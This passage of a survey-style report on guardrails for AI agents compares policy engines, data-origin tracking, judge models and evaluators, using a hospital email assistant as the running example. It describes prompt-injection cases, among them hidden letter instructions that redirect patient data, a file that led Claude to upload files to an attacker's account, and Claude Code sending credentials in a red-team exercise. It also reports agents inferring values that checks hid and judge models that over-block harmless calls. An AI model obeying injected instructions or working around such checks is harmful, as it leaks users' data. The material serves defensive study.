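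NOMOS takes its facts from tool results and from what the user types, never from the agent's own claims, so the model can't invent a confirmation. For the hospital, though, a clerk's message asking to send the email is poor evidence that the patient agreed to it.

### Formally verified rules

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Rules can refer to the past as well as the present, so a policy can require that the agent looked up an order before changing it, or that it changes the order only once. The decision follows a fixed formula:

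allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check failed with an error)

A proof shows that the program's decisions always match the formal definition of the policy language. The software takes its facts from the live database and a log of earlier events, and it ignores any claim of approval in a tool result.

One study tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, first without a guard, then with a guard that only refused forbidden calls, and finally with one that also identified the violated rule and gave a hint.

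| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a judge model found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros in the first row are expected, because the software never runs a call that its own policy denies. The last row is a better test of whether that policy matches the original text, and violations there fell by only about a third to two fifths. Some of the remaining violations were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements that the formal policy left out.

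Task completion fell modestly. When the model was told why a call failed, the rate dropped to 70.9 per cent, which could be chance, though a small real loss is also possible. Without that feedback, it dropped to 68.9 per cent, which was a statistically significant fall, so the feedback seems useful. It also reduced pointless repetition, with blocked calls falling from 983 to 719.

On a second benchmark, which tests agents against malicious instructions, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. It also cut the completion rate of legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because the researchers had granted no permission to change anything. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely needed such changes, completion stayed at about 75 per cent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. The overall attack figure is therefore more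 informative about a read-only assistant than about one that has to send email.

LEANGUARD cannot determine the effects of a general shell command, so it stops the command. Calls to tools of this kind made up 13 per cent of those it stopped on the second benchmark. Stopping such calls is the safe choice, and it would be fine for the hospital's assistant, which has no shell, but not for a coding agent.

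The proof doesn't cover everything the guarantee depends on. An LLM drafted the Lean rules and people corrected them, so the rules may misstate the written policy. The software that reads the database could also report its contents incorrectly.

### Contracts between agents, and models as judges

When several agents share a task, a policy also has to cover what they may ask of each other. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) has the application's owner write a charter for each agent, setting out its role, permitted capabilities and the content it may send or receive. A control plane, the software that applies these charters, also holds a list of permitted routes. In the hospital, the records agent could send a summary to the correspondence agent but couldn't reach the mail server directly. If an outside company runs one of the agents, MAS-Guard can check the messages that agent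 sends and receives but not what happens inside it.

Hard-coded rules check the routes, message formats and capabilities, while a separate language model judges whether the content fits the charter. Other model-based checks look for injected instructions and tool calls the user didn't ask for. Each check can allow an event, give the agent feedback, ask a person or block the event. If the checks disagree, the system applies the strictest decision.

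Kachuee and colleagues switched parts of the system on and off in tests with GPT-5.6-Terra on six benchmarks:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed code only | 26.4% |
| Model judging charters only | 21.7% |
| Model checking injections and tool calls only | 7.8% |
| Both kinds of model-based check | 5.1% |
| All | 4.8% |

Fixed code contributed almost nothing, in apparent conflict with the results from NOMOS and LEANGUARD. The fixed checks here didn't test whether a recipient was legitimate or whether a customer had confirmed, so an attack that used a permitted route and format would pass. The result also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Going by the number of cases in each, the largest accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Its attacks are designed to make a model waste computing time on irrelevant reasoning, which permission rules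 aren't meant to stop.

In one case, the user asked for a quiz for a single student, and the request grew to include access to every student's records. The local checks let it pass because the routes and formats were valid, but the model that read the charter blocked it. Using a model is an advantage here because it is difficult to write a fixed rule for judging whether a request has outgrown its purpose.

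A model can also make the whole decision for each call. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a model decides whether the agent has met the policy's conditions for a tool that changes data, and software blocks the tool until the model approves. The block is reliable, but the model's decision can still be wrong. The check also adds time. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a model reads the whole conversation before each such call, and found that it raised average running time by 74 per cent, while their own compiled rules took microseconds.

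### Tracking where data came from

Most of these methods judge a call when it is about to run. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, also keeps track of how the data got there. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
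3. When the plan needs a detail from an untrusted document, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to a different clinic that is also on the hospital's approved list. A check on the recipient would pass that address. In CaMeL, the letter can't add an email to the plan, because the privileged model never reads it. If the plan already includes an email and takes its address from the letter, the address's label records that source, and the policy can require one from the clerk or the hospital's directory.

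The same labels can block legitimate work when the letter is the only place the specialist's address appears. Yu and colleagues had the same problem with a simpler rule about origins in NOMOS. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the rule blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. They also report that CaMeL reduced task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

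Labels protect only the part of the system that carries them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that errors tend to occur at the boundary between the tracked part and everything else. A shared folder that doesn't store labels would be such a boundary.

Tracking the data also doesn't help much if the harmful instruction comes from a source the system trusts. Kachuee and colleagues tested FIDES, another system of this kind. FIDES reduced the attack success rate from 23.1 per cent to zero on a benchmark of privacy leaks, but only from 44.6 to 39.3 per cent on one that includes malicious instructions in the user's own message.

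CaMeL makes its decisions one call at a time, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as "answer or escalate every referral before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that examines the plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a map of possible states and checks every path through it. The hospital's approval rule could read:

AG(send_outside ⇒ approved)

Here AG means "in every state on every path". If some path sends the email without approval, the checker returns that path and the model can revise its plan. The method treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

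### Where control belongs

Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control" and consider default denial at the tool call the most important pattern for securing agents. The main argument is that a prompt relies on the model to enforce its own limits while it reads text that may be intended to change them. AWS and Redpanda both sell controls of this kind, but independent results from LEANGUARD also support the approach.

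In Redpanda's trials, checks outside the agent nearly eliminated leaks and forbidden actions, but the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. The share completed without a leak rose by about 22 percentage points. Agents still sometimes worked out what the checks had hidden. Four answers contained an exact protected value that had never reached the model, and in another trial the agent learned something from the number of rows left after filtering.

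Better models and classifiers can also help prevent attacks. Yu and colleagues cite a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, trained to resist injected instructions, that let through 1.9 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. Their own compiled rules let through between 0 and 3.6 per cent on its four parts. The results aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and attacks, but training can achieve a lot, and it doesn't need a register of tools. A builder can't get the same benefit just by choosing a larger model. In the tests of LEANGUARD, direct attacks on unguarded agents succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time with the smallest Qwen model and 74.4 per cent with one about eleven times its size. The largest model, from a later release, had a lower rate than both, at 40.3 per cent.

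Koch would instead reserve run-time enforcement for precise rules about observable facts, as *Beyond Task Success* does, especially where the harm is hard to undo. In his example of a purchasing agent, a rule that orders above €5,000 need human approval is a good candidate for run-time enforcement. He leaves the rule that suppliers should be ranked fairly to the design of the ranking, audits and human review.

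Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, arguing that no single layer can certify an agent as safe. Some facts are available before the agent observes its surroundings, others only afterwards, and others only while it acts. Their main example is a care robot, for which all three stages matter. An email assistant has no movements to control, so the claim that exactly three layers are necessary doesn't carry over well. They also concede that one component could be enough if it contained all three stages. The point that facts become available at different times still applies, as the hospital's input filter illustrates.

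Dividing the work doesn't mean that every layer makes up for the others. If safety requires three layers each to do a different job, and each does its job 99 per cent of the time, the guaranteed minimum for all three together is:

1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97

Whatever else the hospital does, a deterministic check for its rule belongs at the email call, where the relevant facts are available together. A well-trained model still helps because it will propose fewer forbidden emails, leaving fewer for the check and the doctor to catch.

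### When the policy itself is wrong

All of this assumes that someone can write the policy down correctly, but even a short sentence can have two reasonable readings. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, the unguarded agent broke the policy in 36.8 per cent of its state-changing calls. If each change needs its own confirmation, the figure is 66.3 per cent. The policy's owner has to choose between these readings because software can't, preferably before an engineer or an LLM implements one of them by accident.

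Translating a policy into rules can also introduce errors. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule below it permits only amounts under 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows how easily a valid rule can differ from the sentence it came from. AWS also lets builders write policies in plain language, which is easier but adds another translation to check.

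Researchers have tried several ways to catch such errors. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), one LLM writes Cedar rules, software tests them, and another LLM judges whether they match the original text. Yu and colleagues replay the finished rules over old conversations and look for rules that would have blocked many actions in successful runs. In one telecom policy, the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" had become a ban on sending requests for overdue bills, which would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay finds rules that are too strict, but it is much less likely to find a missing rule, because nothing in the record looks wrong when the gate allows a call.

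A missing rule is also the most dangerous kind of mistake when every layer uses the same policy. If the hospital forgets to list dates of birth as identifiers, the retrieval check, the email check and the output check all let them through. With separately written rules, one of the people writing them might have included dates of birth. But separate rules drift apart, and an attacker has to get past only the weakest check if no other check covers that route.

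Millstone and colleagues limit part of the risk by giving the data's owner and the agent's builder separate policies. The owner's policy sets the maximum that any agent may do, and the builder's can only narrow it, so a careless builder can't open up the patient records. A mistake by the owner still affects every agent. The hospital can reduce that risk by having a second person review each change, trying it on one ward first and keeping the previous version ready to restore. It should also keep the database account's own restrictions, which don't depend on the central policy. Every layer depends on the decision point, so if it fails, the choice between failing open and failing closed applies to the whole assistant.

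Delay is a small problem for fixed rules, which run so quickly that connecting to the decision point over the network may take longer than the decision. Model judges are slower, and people are slower still. Under the hospital's policy, a specialist may wait an hour for an anonymous summary because the only doctor who can approve it is operating. The hospital could let a second clinician approve summaries, or drop the approval for standard lab reports once it trusts the software that removes the identifiers.

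No permission rule can define every harmful thing an assistant might write. LEANGUARD checks only tool calls. In customer service and travel, attacks that caused harm through the text of the reply still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of runs with the guard, compared with 41.0 per cent without it. In the medical tests, direct attacks could still make an agent distort a diagnosis or ignore an allergy. The hospital's assistant could tell a nurse the wrong dose even if it read only permitted records and sent nothing outside. Preventing that takes a more accurate model, an output check that compares the dose with a drug reference, or a nurse who looks it up.

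## Measuring gaps between layers

The hospital can find out whether its layers apply the same policy by sending one forbidden request through the assistant in several forms and recording where each version stops. Gupta and colleagues' conditioned divergence comes from a test of this kind that changes one thing, whether the model has tools. A fuller test has these steps:

1. Choose one policy and one intent. Here the policy is the rule about patient identifiers, and the intent is to get an invented patient's number to an outside clinic.
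2. Write a plain version of the request as the baseline.
3. Change the format, the channel, the tool or the path between agents, one at a time, while keeping the intent the same.
4. Record each layer's decision (allow, deny, ask, error or not reached) and the final effect.
5. Do the same with requests that the policy permits.

The test system should hold only invented patients, and its mail server should store messages instead of delivering them.

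With four formats, four channels, three tools and three agent paths, testing every combination takes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 versions of each request. Changing one thing at a time takes only 11 versions, including the baseline, and shows which change affected the result. This method can miss a gap that appears only when two things change together, such as an unusual encoding inside a tool result, so the tester should add a few combinations that the product documentation suggests are weak.

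Each version needs two kinds of run. The first has every check switched on and shows what would happen in the hospital, but an early block prevents the later checks from running. The second therefore logs each check's result without blocking anything, as in Matsuzaki's test. The tester also has to repeat any run that involves a model, because the model's behaviour varies. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By this rule, the true rate could be up to 2.3 per cent, and higher for attacks unlike the ones in the test.

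### An invented set of results

The results below are invented to show how such a test might look for the hospital.

| Request | Input filter | Model | Check at tool dispatch | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: typed plainly, for sending by email | Allow | Refuse | Not reached | Nothing sent |
| Forbidden: invisible character inside the number | Allow | Call email tool | Deny | Nothing sent |
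| Forbidden: number in an attached photograph | Allow | Call email tool | Allow | Number leaves |
| Forbidden: number in a web search | Allow | Call search tool | Not reached | Number leaves |
| Forbidden: a second agent sends the email | Allow | Call email tool | Deny | Nothing sent |
| Permitted: anonymous summary to the clinic | Allow | Call email tool | Ask, then allow | Email arrives |
| Permitted: named record to another ward | Allow | Call email tool | Deny | Nothing sent |
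| Permitted: web search for the clinic's address | Allow | Call search tool | Not reached | Address found |

The assistant stopped three of the five forbidden requests and completed two of the three permitted ones. The hospital needs both figures, because an assistant that blocked everything would stop all five forbidden requests but complete none of the permitted ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar problem in Ge's tests on Chinese text, where it caught 99.2 per cent of malicious plugin calls but also blocked 87.5 per cent of harmless ones.

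The two leaks need different repairs because the dispatch check received the photograph but couldn't read it, while the web search never went through a check. The model's refusal of the plainly typed request doesn't show that the dispatch check works, because the refusal kept the check from running. The tester should also give that check the call that the model refused to write, in case a later model writes it. The record was probably blocked because an address was missing from the hospital's internal list. Running the permitted requests without guardrails would confirm this, since a model can also fail an ordinary task on its own.

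The final effect has to include whose account received the data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a flaw in Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload other files through Anthropic's programming interface to an attacker's account. The network check allowed the upload because the interface was on the list of approved destinations. A test that recorded only the destination, and not the account, would have passed this upload. Anthropic's fix allows only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

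Isolation can also hide an effect from the tester. Customers' security software could not inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine, so their administrators had to collect event logs afterwards. The tester therefore needs a separate record of what happened, as in guardscope.

The hospital should rerun the whole set after any change of model, tool or policy. The choice of model alone can make a large difference. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4 per cent against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna. A builder who switched from Sol to Luna to save money would more than double the risk of a successful attack, even with the same policy.

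Results also don't carry over between channels. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic recorded no successful injections in 200 attempts when it tested Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 per cent.

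The hospital should also run the tests on a schedule, because some changes come without notice. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted by a third party can start behaving differently at any time after a customer approves it.

### Checks that miss the same attacks

Builders often add a second check in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. For checks A and B on the same path:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

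If two checks each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent. If the same attacks get past both, together they still miss 10 per cent, and the second check adds nothing.

Both checks also have to be on the attack's path. If the errors are independent but the second check covers only 80 per cent of attacks, the combined miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. An attacker who can choose the route will use the uncovered one, where the miss rate is still 10 per cent.

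Ge's results can be used to work out how often two real checks miss the same calls. On 457 malicious calls in the Chinese test set, Qwen3.5-9B missed 3.5 per cent, or 16 calls, and GPT-4o-mini missed 7.0 per cent, or 32. Ge calculated that a system that blocked a call only when both judges objected would miss 8.1 per cent, or 37 calls. Since 16 + 32 − 37 = 11, both judges must have missed the same 11 calls. If their errors were independent, they would have missed only about one call in common.

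When Qwen missed an attack, GPT-4o-mini also missed it 69 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent overall. The overlap was almost the same on the English test set, where both judges missed 10 calls, compared with one expected if their misses were independent. Ge's paired significance tests, which depend on how many calls only one judge caught, are also consistent with these counts.

Ge didn't report results for a system that blocks a call if either judge flags it, so the last row below is calculated from the published rates by the same method. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, calculated here on the assumption that one call in a hundred is an attack.

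| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless calls blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 96.5% | 34.1% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 93.0% | 3.2% | 22.7% |
| Block if both object | 91.9% | 1.9% | 32.8% |
| Block if either objects | 97.6% | 35.3% | 2.7% |

When either judge can block a call, the catch rate is less than five percentage points higher than with GPT-4o-mini alone, but eleven times as many harmless calls are blocked. Requiring both judges to object produces fewer false alarms and slightly more misses. Adding a check therefore makes a system stricter or more lenient depending on how the builder combines the answers.

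The overlap is probably larger for attacks designed to fool a judge. Ge wrote 30 such cases, and detection fell to 50 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 63 per cent for both Qwen models. False claims of authority were the hardest to catch. Thirty cases are too few for precise rates, but all three judges did worse on the same set.

Anthropic describes a more extreme case from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, instructing it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic's explanation is that its model-layer defences judge an action by what the user wants, and this instruction came from the user. Another model that judged by the same standard would probably have approved it too. A limit on network traffic or on reading the credentials file would have stopped the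 transfer, because neither depends on the user's intent.

For the hospital, a filter that reads the email and a rule that checks its recipient against a list are less likely to fail on the same inputs than two language models reading the same conversation. But if the filter and the rule use the same database field to identify outside clinics, one wrong entry makes both fail.

### Repeated attempts

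A low failure rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Readers can compare this formula with published measurements. The figures for Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic's post, those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier. The security firm Gray Swan ran all the tests, but the figures don't all come from the same test, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

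| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |

Repeated attempts raised the risk a great deal in every row, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half the scenarios were immune and each attempt on the rest had a 9.4 per cent chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7 per cent, as for Opus 4.5, but at least one of ten attempts would succeed only 31 per cent of the time, and that figure could never exceed 50 per cent, however many attempts were made.

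The row for Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence because Anthropic rounded the single-attempt rate. If the true rate were 0.05 per cent, 100 independent attempts would give 4.9 per cent, close to the measured result. The attempts were also adaptive, so the attacker could learn from each failure. This raises the success rate, so the formula doesn't give an upper limit.

Someone who posts letters to the hospital gets less feedback than the attackers in these tests, but may be able to send far more than 100. What protects the hospital is noticing the failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm that leads staff to block the sender for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then:

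0.001 ÷ (1 − 0.999 × 0.9) ≈ 1%

This holds no matter how many letters the attacker sends, as long as staff act on the alarm and the attacker can't return under another name.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Staff are less likely to act on alarms if most of them are false. Let r be the share of attacks that a check catches, f the share of harmless calls that it blocks by mistake, and π the share of all calls that are attacks. By Bayes' rule:

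precision = r × π ÷ (r × π + f × (1 − π))

Ge's figure of 22.7 per cent comes from r = 93.0 per cent, f = 3.2 per cent and π = 1 per cent. At these rates, 10,000 calls would include 100 attacks, and the judge would catch 93 of them. It would also block about 317 of the 9,900 harmless calls, so only 93 of its roughly 410 alarms would be genuine.

One passage in Ge's paper attributes this figure to the best local judge, but the underlying rates are from GPT-4o-mini, a cloud model. The best single local judge, Qwen2.5-14B, has a precision of 9.3 per cent at the same attack rate. Precision also varies with language. On the English set, GPT-4o-mini blocked 12.3 per cent of harmless calls, which lowers its precision to 7.3 per cent.

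An attack rate of one in a hundred is probably high for a hospital. At one in a thousand, GPT-4o-mini's precision on the Chinese set would fall from 22.7 to 2.8 per cent. If the assistant made 5,000 tool calls a day, the judge would block about 160 harmless ones even on a day without an attack.

Lowering the false-alarm rate raises precision much more than catching the last few attacks. If one input in a hundred were an attack, a judge that caught every attack but had GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 24 per cent. Anthropic reports a lower false-alarm rate for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The classifier catches about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions (steps the user didn't ask for) and blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. If one command in a hundred were overeager, about 68 per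 cent of the classifier's blocks would be correct. At one in a thousand, about 17 per cent would be. The comparison with Ge's judge is loose, because the two check for different problems.

A false alarm can waste time and also block an attempt to stop harm. Willison (2026) describes a test in which auto mode allowed a malicious process to start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it.

Sending every alarm to a person doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those prompts may have deserved approval. A sandbox that let routine commands run without asking cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent. The hospital's policy already limits approvals in a similar way, requiring them only for outside messages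 that draw on a record.

### The evaluator changes the result

All these rates depend on someone, or some software, deciding whether a run was safe. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared several ways of making that decision on the same runs. Two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, handled 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Im ran each task three times under four arrangements of safeguards, which gave 90 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 runs, and scored every run in four ways:

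- Benchmark scoring compares the final database and required actions with the correct answer.
- A model judge reads the conversation and the tool calls.
- A second judge gets the written policy as well.
- A fixed check at the moment of action asks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened.

The model judge agreed with benchmark scoring on only 56.2 per cent of runs, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. A team that tested the judge only for consistency would have found almost no problems, because the judge gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it scored a run twice.

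To find out which evaluators were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs and then settled their disagreements. They didn't see any evaluator's verdict or the benchmark's answers. Im also tried stronger judges on these runs. In the table, a forbidden change is one the agent made when the task called for none. The middle column also counts required changes the agent didn't make and changes that were wrong in content or timing.

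| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about a change caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Fixed check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

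The weaker judges passed nearly every forbidden change, with or without the policy. In one run, the judge passed a polite conversation in which the agent cancelled a flight against the airline's rules. With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected 40 of the 55 correct runs. Without it, Sol missed six of the 11 forbidden changes and rejected 11 of the correct runs.

The fixed check's perfect score on the 11 forbidden changes was nearly guaranteed. Im counted a run as a forbidden change only if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the task called for no change, and the check itself uses the second condition. The middle column is a harder test, and there the check caught fewer than half of the wrong decisions. Most of those it missed were changes that the task called for but the agent got wrong, such as an incorrect detail or bad timing. The check also needs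 someone to state beforehand whether each task should lead to a change, which the judges had to work out themselves.

For the hospital, the equivalent check would test whether the request called for an email and whether one went out. It would pass a summary containing the patient's number, because the clerk had asked for an email. The hospital's evaluator therefore also has to search the delivered message for identifiers.

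The choice of evaluator could also change conclusions about a guardrail. For example, a judge model counted LEANGUARD's remaining violations, and some of those it counted were judging errors.

Im also used the fixed check to test the safeguards, in which a model reviewed each change before it was made. Without the safeguards, 11.1 per cent of runs overall contained a forbidden change (19.3 per cent for the airline and 0.8 per cent for the shop). Adding them did not reduce this rate by a statistically significant amount. One possible reason, based on the logs, is that the reviewing model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and more than half of the shop's tool results were longer than that. In one run, an order's status appeared at character 950, so the reviewer could not see it and rejected a legitimate change five times.

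Im traced this fault in only two runs and didn't repeat the experiment with the fault fixed, so how much it contributed to the overall result is unknown. A record of decisions alone would have shown only the reviewer's repeated rejections. The hospital should store the exact text that each check received as well as its decision.

The study covers two kinds of customer service, and all its models came from OpenAI, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. It is easier to check whether a patient's number reached an outside mailbox than whether an agent followed an airline's policy, because software can search the mailbox. Deciding whether an anonymous summary might still identify someone requires human judgement, and people's judgements also differ. In 65 per cent of runs, Im and the second annotator, reading the same policy, agreed on whether the agent had complied. Their agreement rose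 to 74 per cent after they met to align their criteria.
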